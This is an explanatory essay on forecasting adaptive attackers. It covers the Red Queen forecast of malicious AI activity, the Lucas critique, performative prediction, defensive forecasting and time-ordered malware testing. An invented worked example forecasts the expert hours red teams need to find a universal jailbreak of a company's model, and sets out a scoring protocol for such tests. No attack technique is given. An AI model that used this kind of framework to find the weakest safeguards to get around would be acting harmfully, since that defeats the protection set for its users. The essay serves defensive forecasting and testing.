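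*Controlling bad-actor-artificial intelligence activity at scale across online battlefields* (Johnson, Sear and Illari, 2024) predicted that malicious AI activity on social media would occur daily by mid-2024. It is one of the few dated forecasts of malicious AI use that tries to account for an adapting opponent. Its "Red Queen" approach is named after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to keep running to stay in the same place. Neil Johnson, a physicist, had earlier used the same approach to study attacks by insurgents.

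The method assumes that the time between attacks follows a power law:

τₙ = τ₁ × n^(−b)

where τ₁ is the first interval, τₙ is the nth, and b measures how quickly attackers pull ahead of defenders. If b is zero, neither side gains and attacks come at a steady rate. If b is positive, the intervals shrink. There was too little data on AI attacks to estimate the curve directly, so the forecast used two proxies: attacks by automated trading programs on US financial markets in 2008, and cyberattacks on US infrastructure in 2013.

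The date depends heavily on b. Suppose the first interval is 100 days:

| b | Attacks before the interval falls to one day | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 17 months |
| 0.75 | About 460 | 4 years |
| 0.5 | 10,000 | 54 years |

A forecaster who takes b from a different kind of attack therefore needs a good reason to think it applies. Trading programs in 2008 faced different defenders, made money differently and did not have to persuade anyone. The method also treats b as constant. The value of b reflects defenders' past responses, because these helped determine the intervals in the proxy data, but a new defence could change b and therefore the forecast date.

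The 2023 preprint gave the date as early 2024, and the published version changed it to mid-2024, a small shift for a method this sensitive. But the published version came out in January 2024, just as the first date was arriving, so readers never had a fixed forecast to check.

Nobody seems to have published a test of either date, and the forecast's wording makes it hard to test. If one AI-written scam post per day counts as daily activity, the forecast was almost certainly right, and probably described something already happening when the preprint appeared. If daily activity means a new harmful campaign every day, a test would have required defining a campaign and counting campaigns across platforms. Barracuda found that AI wrote at least half of detected spam by April 2025, but this doesn't settle the question because it concerns email and a later date.

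The NCSC's forecasts are clearer about probability. In January 2024 it judged that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks over the next two years, and British intelligence analysts use that phrase for a probability of at least 95%. But the NCSC didn't say how large the increase would be. The marked rise came about eight months after the two years ended, but a smaller rise within that period would have been enough to make the forecast correct.

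A newer NCSC forecast is easier to check because it specifies an event, a place and a date. According to Martin, the agency considers it "highly likely" (80–90%) that criminals will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure by 2028. Investigators will still have to agree on what makes malware AI-powered.

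## How to build a forecast that includes the opponent

Neil Johnson's forecast used the speed at which attackers had pulled ahead in earlier contests and assumed it would stay the same whatever defenders did. Economists had a similar problem in the 1970s, when they used records of people's behavior under one policy to predict their behavior under another. The economists' debate and more recent work on machine learning help identify which parts of a security forecast can rely on past data.

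### The Lucas critique

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* that a relationship estimated under one policy can fail under another, because people adjust their decisions when policy changes. One of his examples was the Phillips curve, which describes how unemployment tends to be low when inflation is high. The large forecasting models of the time implied that a government could keep unemployment low permanently by accepting more inflation.

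In Lucas's model, a firm that sees the price of its product rise can't tell whether customers want more of that product or all prices are rising. Only the first is a reason to produce more, so firms respond to part of each unexpected rise. That part is

τ²/(σ² + τ²)

where τ² measures how much the prices of individual goods vary around the average, and σ² measures how much the average varies around what firms expected. If the two are equal, firms respond to half of each surprise. If a new policy makes σ² nine times as large as τ², they respond to a tenth. If inflation is high but steady, firms expect it and don't respond at all. A forecaster who had measured a response of one half under the old policy would greatly overestimate the effect of the new one.

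A bank can make the same mistake. Suppose fraudulent payments above £500 account for 80% of its losses. The bank might expect blocking these payments to cut losses by 80%, but that figure comes from a time when thieves faced no limit. Once they discover the limit, many will take smaller amounts.

Lucas accepted that economists' short-term forecasts were good. Forecasters kept correcting their models. If a model's forecasts had been too high for several quarters, they lowered the next one by the average error. This works when people adapt slowly, but Lucas warned that over longer periods, ignoring the causes of the drift leads to "large, unpredictable errors". People can also respond immediately to a change, as when a government announces a temporary income tax and they start spending a larger share of their after-tax income straight away.

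He also thought that responses were easier to predict when a government announced a rule and explained it, because people then knew what they were responding to. Card companies did this when they set dates on which shops without chip readers would become liable for fraud. AI companies often change their safeguards without saying so. Secrecy may slow attackers down, but it also makes their response harder to forecast.

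### Predictions that change the outcome

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the predicted outcome. For instance, when a navigation app predicts that a road will be empty, it sends drivers there and the road fills. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in the survey *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, trace the problem to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that an authoritative economic forecast would invalidate itself. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that a public forecast can still come true if the outcome changes continuously with the forecast.

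Suppose fraud losses would be $50 billion if nobody published a forecast, and that each $1 billion in a published forecast leads banks to prevent $0.25 billion of fraud. A forecast of $50 billion would be wrong, because losses would fall to $37.5 billion. A forecast of $40 billion would come true. Now suppose banks act only if the forecast is at least $40 billion, and that their action reduces losses to $20 billion. No single figure can come true, because any forecast below $40 billion leads to losses of $50 billion and any other forecast leads to losses of $20 billion. The forecaster can avoid the problem by publishing both figures, $50 billion if banks don't act and $20 billion if they do.

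A spam filter is performative too, since senders change their messages in response to it. The usual remedy is to retrain the filter on the new messages, which provokes another change. Perdomo and colleagues asked when this cycle settles. It does so at a stable point, which is a model that does best on the data its own use produces:

θ* = argmin_θ E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ*)

Here θ is the model's settings, and ℓ is its loss on an item Z. D(θ*) is the mix of items that appears when the model with settings θ* is in use. A developer who retrains the model at a stable point gets the same model back.

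For example, suppose a filter gives a suspicious word a weight w, and senders use the word less when the weight is higher. If the best weight for the next round is 6 − 0.5w, the stable point is 4. Starting from zero, retraining gives weights of 6, 3, 4.5 and 3.75, which approach 4. If senders respond twice as strongly, the best next weight is 6 − w. The stable point is now 3, but retraining from zero alternates between 6 and 0 indefinitely. Dalvi and colleagues simulated a contest between filter and sender in 2004, and it swung back and forth similarly.

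Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining reaches a single stable point if

ε < γ/β

where ε is how strongly the data respond to a change in the model. The loss must be strongly convex, meaning that it forms a bowl with a curvature of at least γ, so each round has one clear best setting. It must also be smooth, meaning that its slope changes by at most β for each unit of change in the data or the settings. Each round of retraining then multiplies the distance from the stable point by εβ/γ or less. At a value of 0.5, three rounds remove at least seven eighths of the distance. If any of the three conditions fails, retraining may never settle. Large neural networks generally don't have bowl-shaped losses, so the theorem doesn't cover them.

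Developers can sometimes stop the swings by training on older data as well. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) proves that this reaches a stable point in a wider class of problems. In the example that never settled, training on the last two rounds together gives weights that start at 6, 3, 1.5 and 3.75 and gradually approach 3. The review *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes another method, which trains the model for a range of possible responses around the expected one.

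A stable filter can be a poor one. It may miss half of all spam and still be the best filter for the spam that senders now produce, while a very different filter would have driven many of them out of business. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data a developer sees there never contradict the model. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which retraining settles on the model with the highest loss. But Perdomo and colleagues proved that stable models are close to the best ones when the loss is strongly convex and the response to the model is weak.

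For a forecast of several years, the theory's most doubtful assumption is that the response never changes, so using the same model at two different times must produce the same data. But attackers get better tools, which move the stable point. If a new tool changed the best next weight in the first example from 6 − 0.5w to 9 − 0.5w, the stable point would move from 4 to 6. The theory can help a developer judge whether retraining will settle down, but someone still has to forecast the attackers' tools.

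### Defensive forecasting

Another approach makes no assumptions about the opponent. In defensive forecasting, which Vovk, Takemura and Shafer introduced in 2005, the forecaster chooses each prediction to correct past errors. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) begins with a simple case, in which someone predicts each month whether an event will happen and wants the average prediction to match the event's actual frequency. The forecaster predicts 0% in the first month and then predicts whatever happened the month before, so the prediction after a month with a break-in is 100%.

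After 100 months, the average prediction is within one percentage point of the actual frequency, even if an opponent sees each prediction before acting. But if break-ins occur in alternate months, starting with the first, every prediction is wrong, and the average is right because the errors cancel out.

More demanding versions guarantee calibration, meaning that events given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. They can also guarantee it separately for different kinds of case. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proved that a forecaster can always achieve calibration efficiently, even when the predictions change the outcomes. But he showed that perfectly calibrated predictions may explain none of the variation in what happens. A security agency that gives every company the same 10% chance of a break-in is calibrated if a tenth of them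 suffer one, but no company learns whether its own risk is higher than the others'.

A forecaster can also use no data and still meet a target for how often outcomes fall within a stated range. Suppose the target is for 90% of outcomes to fall below a stated limit. Perdomo and Recht describe a method that meets it by stating an impossibly high limit nine times out of ten and an impossibly low one the rest of the time.

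These guarantees don't help much with a long-range forecast, because they depend on frequent results. In the monthly example, the largest possible error falls from 100 percentage points after one prediction to one point after 100 predictions. A forecaster predicting in 2026 what attacks will cost in 2031 gets no results to learn from until 2031. Correcting past errors also can't show what would happen if a defender doubled its budget. To answer either question, a forecaster needs an explicit account of what each side can do.

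### Choosing what to forecast

The first step is to specify the outcome and the opponent's budget. For example, a forecaster could estimate how many hours a skilled team with the best public tools will need, a year from now, to find a universal jailbreak for a particular company's main model. A forecast that "safeguards will improve" specifies neither the outcome nor the budget.

There are four main kinds of measure to choose from:

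| Measure | Best use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate at a stated budget | Comparing defences in a test | Hardly changes once it is near 0% or 100% |
| Cost or expert time to break the system | Following progress in strong defences | Depends on the testers' skill and luck |
| Losses per unit of activity | Measuring harm in use | Arrives late and misses harm that nobody reports |
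| Prices in attack markets | Noticing changes early | Reflects demand as well as difficulty |

The right measure to forecast depends on the decision. A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know how hard it is to break, and the AI Security Institute's expert hours measure that fairly directly. A bank setting money aside for refunds needs to forecast losses, and Britain's long series on card fraud is a better starting point for that.

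Market prices, such as what criminals pay for a stolen account or an unpublished software flaw, are the hardest to interpret. If the price of stolen accounts doubles, defenders may have made them harder to steal, or buyers may have found a more profitable use for them. The number sold helps distinguish the two, since it falls in the first case and rises in the second. But sellers in illegal markets rarely publish sales figures, and some advertise goods they don't have. Prices are therefore more useful as a warning than as the outcome to forecast.

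### A worked example

All the inputs in this example are invented. Today a team needs 7 expert hours to find a universal jailbreak. Over the next year, better safeguards will multiply that time by 4 and better attacking tools will divide it by 3. The forecast is

7 × 4/3 = 9.3 hours

A forecaster who assumed that attackers would not adapt would predict 28 hours. This forecast gets the direction of change right but is three times too high.

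The two factors need separate estimates because they have different causes. The 4 depends on what the company plans to spend and on what similar spending achieved before. The 3 depends on how soon attackers get better models and how much those models speed up their work. Testers can measure both factors for the past year if the company has kept its old system and the testers have kept their old tools:

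| Expert hours needed | Last year's tools | This year's tools |
|---|---|---|
| Last year's safeguards | 7 | 2.3 |
| This year's safeguards | 28 | 9.3 |

The figure in the bottom right corner is 9.3 hours only if the new tools divide the time by the same factor against old and new safeguards. If the testers measure 5 hours instead, the tools have divided the time against the new safeguards by 5.6, and attackers have adapted to those safeguards in particular. A forecaster who tested the new tools only on the old system would miss that adaptation.

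The next step is to estimate when each change will arrive. Suppose the company installs its new safeguards on the first day and attackers get their tools nine months later. A jailbreak takes 28 hours for the first nine months and 9.3 hours for the last three, or 23 hours on average. If the tools arrive on the first day and the safeguards nine months later, a jailbreak takes 2.3 hours for the first nine months, and the average for the year is 4 hours. Both cases end the year at 9.3 hours, but the company's users are far more exposed in the second. A forecast of harm therefore has to cover the whole year as well as its last day.

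Displacement can matter more than either factor. If a rival company's model is just as useful to attackers and takes 2 hours to jailbreak, most attackers will use it. The first company can still forecast 9.3 hours for its own product, but a government worried about misuse should forecast 2. When harm is measured in money, the forecaster can subtract what attackers recover elsewhere from the losses a defence prevents. Suppose a new defence stops £10 million of fraud in one channel, and 60% of the attempts move to another channel, where they succeed half as often. Attackers recover £3 million, so total losses fall by £7 million.

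Since nobody knows either factor exactly, the forecaster should work out several combinations:

| Safeguards multiply the time by | Attackers stand still | Tools divide it by 1.5 | Tools divide it by 3 | Tools divide it by 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14 hours | 9.3 hours | 4.7 hours | 1.8 hours |
| 4 | 28 hours | 18.7 hours | 9.3 hours | 3.5 hours |
| 8 | 56 hours | 37.3 hours | 18.7 hours | 7 hours |

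With the expected safeguards, the forecast ranges from 3.5 to 18.7 hours depending on the tools. We can turn the table into a probability by leaving out the case in which attackers do not improve, then giving the middle value of each factor a 50% chance and the values on either side 25% each. If the two factors are independent, there is a 31% chance that a jailbreak will take less time a year from now than it does today, which the central forecast of 9.3 hours does not show.

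Independence is a strong assumption, though, because attackers may work harder when safeguards improve more. In the extreme case, attackers always respond to safeguards that multiply the time by 2, 4 or 8 with tools that divide it by 1.5, 3 or 8, respectively. The result is then between 7 and 9.3 hours whatever the company does, so the chance of falling below today's 7 hours is zero. The forecaster should say which assumption the probabilities depend on.

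### Settling and revising the forecast

Before publishing, the forecaster should write down how someone else could judge whether the forecast was right. In the jailbreak example, three teams might attack the company's main public model on a given date with a stated set of tools, and the median of their times would be the result. A jailbreak would count only if it got accurate answers to at least 80% of a fixed list of requests. Using three teams reduces the effect of luck. The criteria should also cover what happens if a team gives up after 40 hours or the company withdraws the model. If a team that gives up is recorded as "more than 40 hours", the median is still usable as long as the other two succeed.

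The forecaster should also decide in advance which events would justify revising the forecast. This makes it harder to explain away bad news or overreact to one alarming incident. One useful check is to attack the old system again after six months. If the time has fallen from 7 hours to 3.5, tools are halving it every six months, or dividing it by 4 each year, and the forecast falls from 9.3 hours to 7. Other reasons to revise include the release of a much better open-weight model, a delay in the company's safeguards, and a new rule about who pays for losses. Each revision should be dated, and the original forecast should stay on record so that people can score both.

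### Testing on time-ordered data

Forecasters can test a method on the past by making a forecast with only what people knew at an earlier date, then comparing it with what happened. The malware study *TESSERACT* shows how much the order of the data can matter. Its extended version uses 259,230 Android apps from 2014 to 2018, about 10% of them malicious. It tests two detectors, a simple statistical classifier called Drebin and a neural network called DeepDrebin. Both use the same features of an app, such as the permissions it requests.

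They scored each detector with F1, which combines the share of malware it catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. A perfect detector scores 1. When the researchers mixed all five years together and split the apps at random, Drebin scored 0.85 and DeepDrebin 0.84. When they trained the detectors on apps from 2014 and tested them on the next four years, the scores fell to 0.47 and 0.36. The average score also varied a lot from one quarter to another:

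| Months after training | Drebin | DeepDrebin |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| 10–12 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| 22–24 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 25–27 | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| 43–45 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| 46–48 | 0.14 | 0.13 |

The decline was too uneven for a straight line to predict. A line through Drebin's scores in the first and fourth quarters gives 0.14 for months 43 to 45, but Drebin scored 0.55. Short tests can also favour the wrong method. In an earlier version of the study, which used 129,000 apps spanning just over three years, deep learning seemed to hold up better than the alternatives. In the extended version, DeepDrebin was still ahead of Drebin after two years, but the two were about equal over four years.

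The researchers set three rules for a fair test. All the training data must be older than the test data. The malicious and legitimate apps must come from the same period, or a detector may learn to tell old apps from new ones. The test must contain a realistic share of malware. Breaking the third rule can completely hide the decline. When the training data was older than the test data but both were 90% malware, DeepDrebin scored 0.84, the same as in the random split.

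Similar rules apply to testing a forecasting method. The forecaster should use figures as first published, because later revisions contain information that nobody had at the time. The forecaster should also test each defence against the attack tools of the period being forecast, not those of the year the defence was built.

Even a time-ordered test can leave out part of the opponent's response. The apps in the study changed partly because Android changed and partly because malware authors were evading the detectors then in use. Few of them had reason to evade Drebin, a research detector that wasn't protecting users' phones. If a company had installed it on millions of phones, its score might have fallen faster. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) deals with the related problem of detecting drift that a model's own predictions cause. A company could look for this drift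 by assigning different detectors to randomly chosen groups of customers and checking whether each detector loses accuracy faster against attacks aimed at its own group than against attacks aimed at other groups.

### Would a plain trend do as well?

Estimates of how attackers will respond are often little better than guesses, so a critic could reasonably prefer to extend the trend in actual losses, which already reflects both sides' past responses. The jailbreak example partly supports this view. If safeguards multiplied the time by 4 and tools divided it by 3 last year as well, the time rose from 5.25 hours to 7. Extending that rise at the same rate gives 9.3 hours, the same result as the longer procedure.

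Some evidence from economics also supports the critic. Ericsson and Irons (1995), in *The Lucas Critique in Practice*, reviewed every article in a large citation index that cited Lucas's paper and found virtually no empirical support for his critique. Estrella and Fuhrer, of the US Federal Reserve, found that some models that include people's expectations may be less stable than simpler ones based on past data. Other economists reply that the usual statistical tests often fail to detect the instability Lucas described. Security may also be a harder case than the economy, because attackers study defences for a living and few households look for weaknesses in a central bank's policy.

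Extrapolating the trend should work well if the record spans many rounds of attack and defence, neither side's rate of progress is about to change, and the forecast covers only the next year or two. Fraud losses on British cards, as a share of spending, met these conditions fairly well after 2010. In such cases, adding a poor estimate of the attackers' response will probably make the forecast worse.

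The trend fails when one side's rate of progress changes. If tools divide the time to find a jailbreak by 8 next year instead of 3, the trend still gives 9.3 hours, but the true figure is 3.5. A trend also misses losses that move outside the series, as when British fraud shifted from cards to persuading customers to send money themselves. For a new kind of attack, there may be no record of losses to extend. And a forecaster can't use a trend to compare policies, which was Lucas's main concern. A company deciding whether to double its spending on safeguards has to estimate, at least roughly, how attackers would respond.

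A forecaster can start from the trend and depart from it only for a stated reason, such as a new liability rule or the expected release of a powerful open-weight model. Where results arrive often, defensive forecasting can combine the two approaches. Perdomo and Recht describe a way to merge several forecasters' probabilities for a series of yes-or-no questions. With 10 forecasters and 100 questions, the merged forecast's average squared error is at most 0.012 higher than the best forecaster's. For comparison, always answering 50% gives an error of 0.25. A bank could use this method on weekly fraud questions and learn within two years whether modeling the criminals had improved its forecasts.
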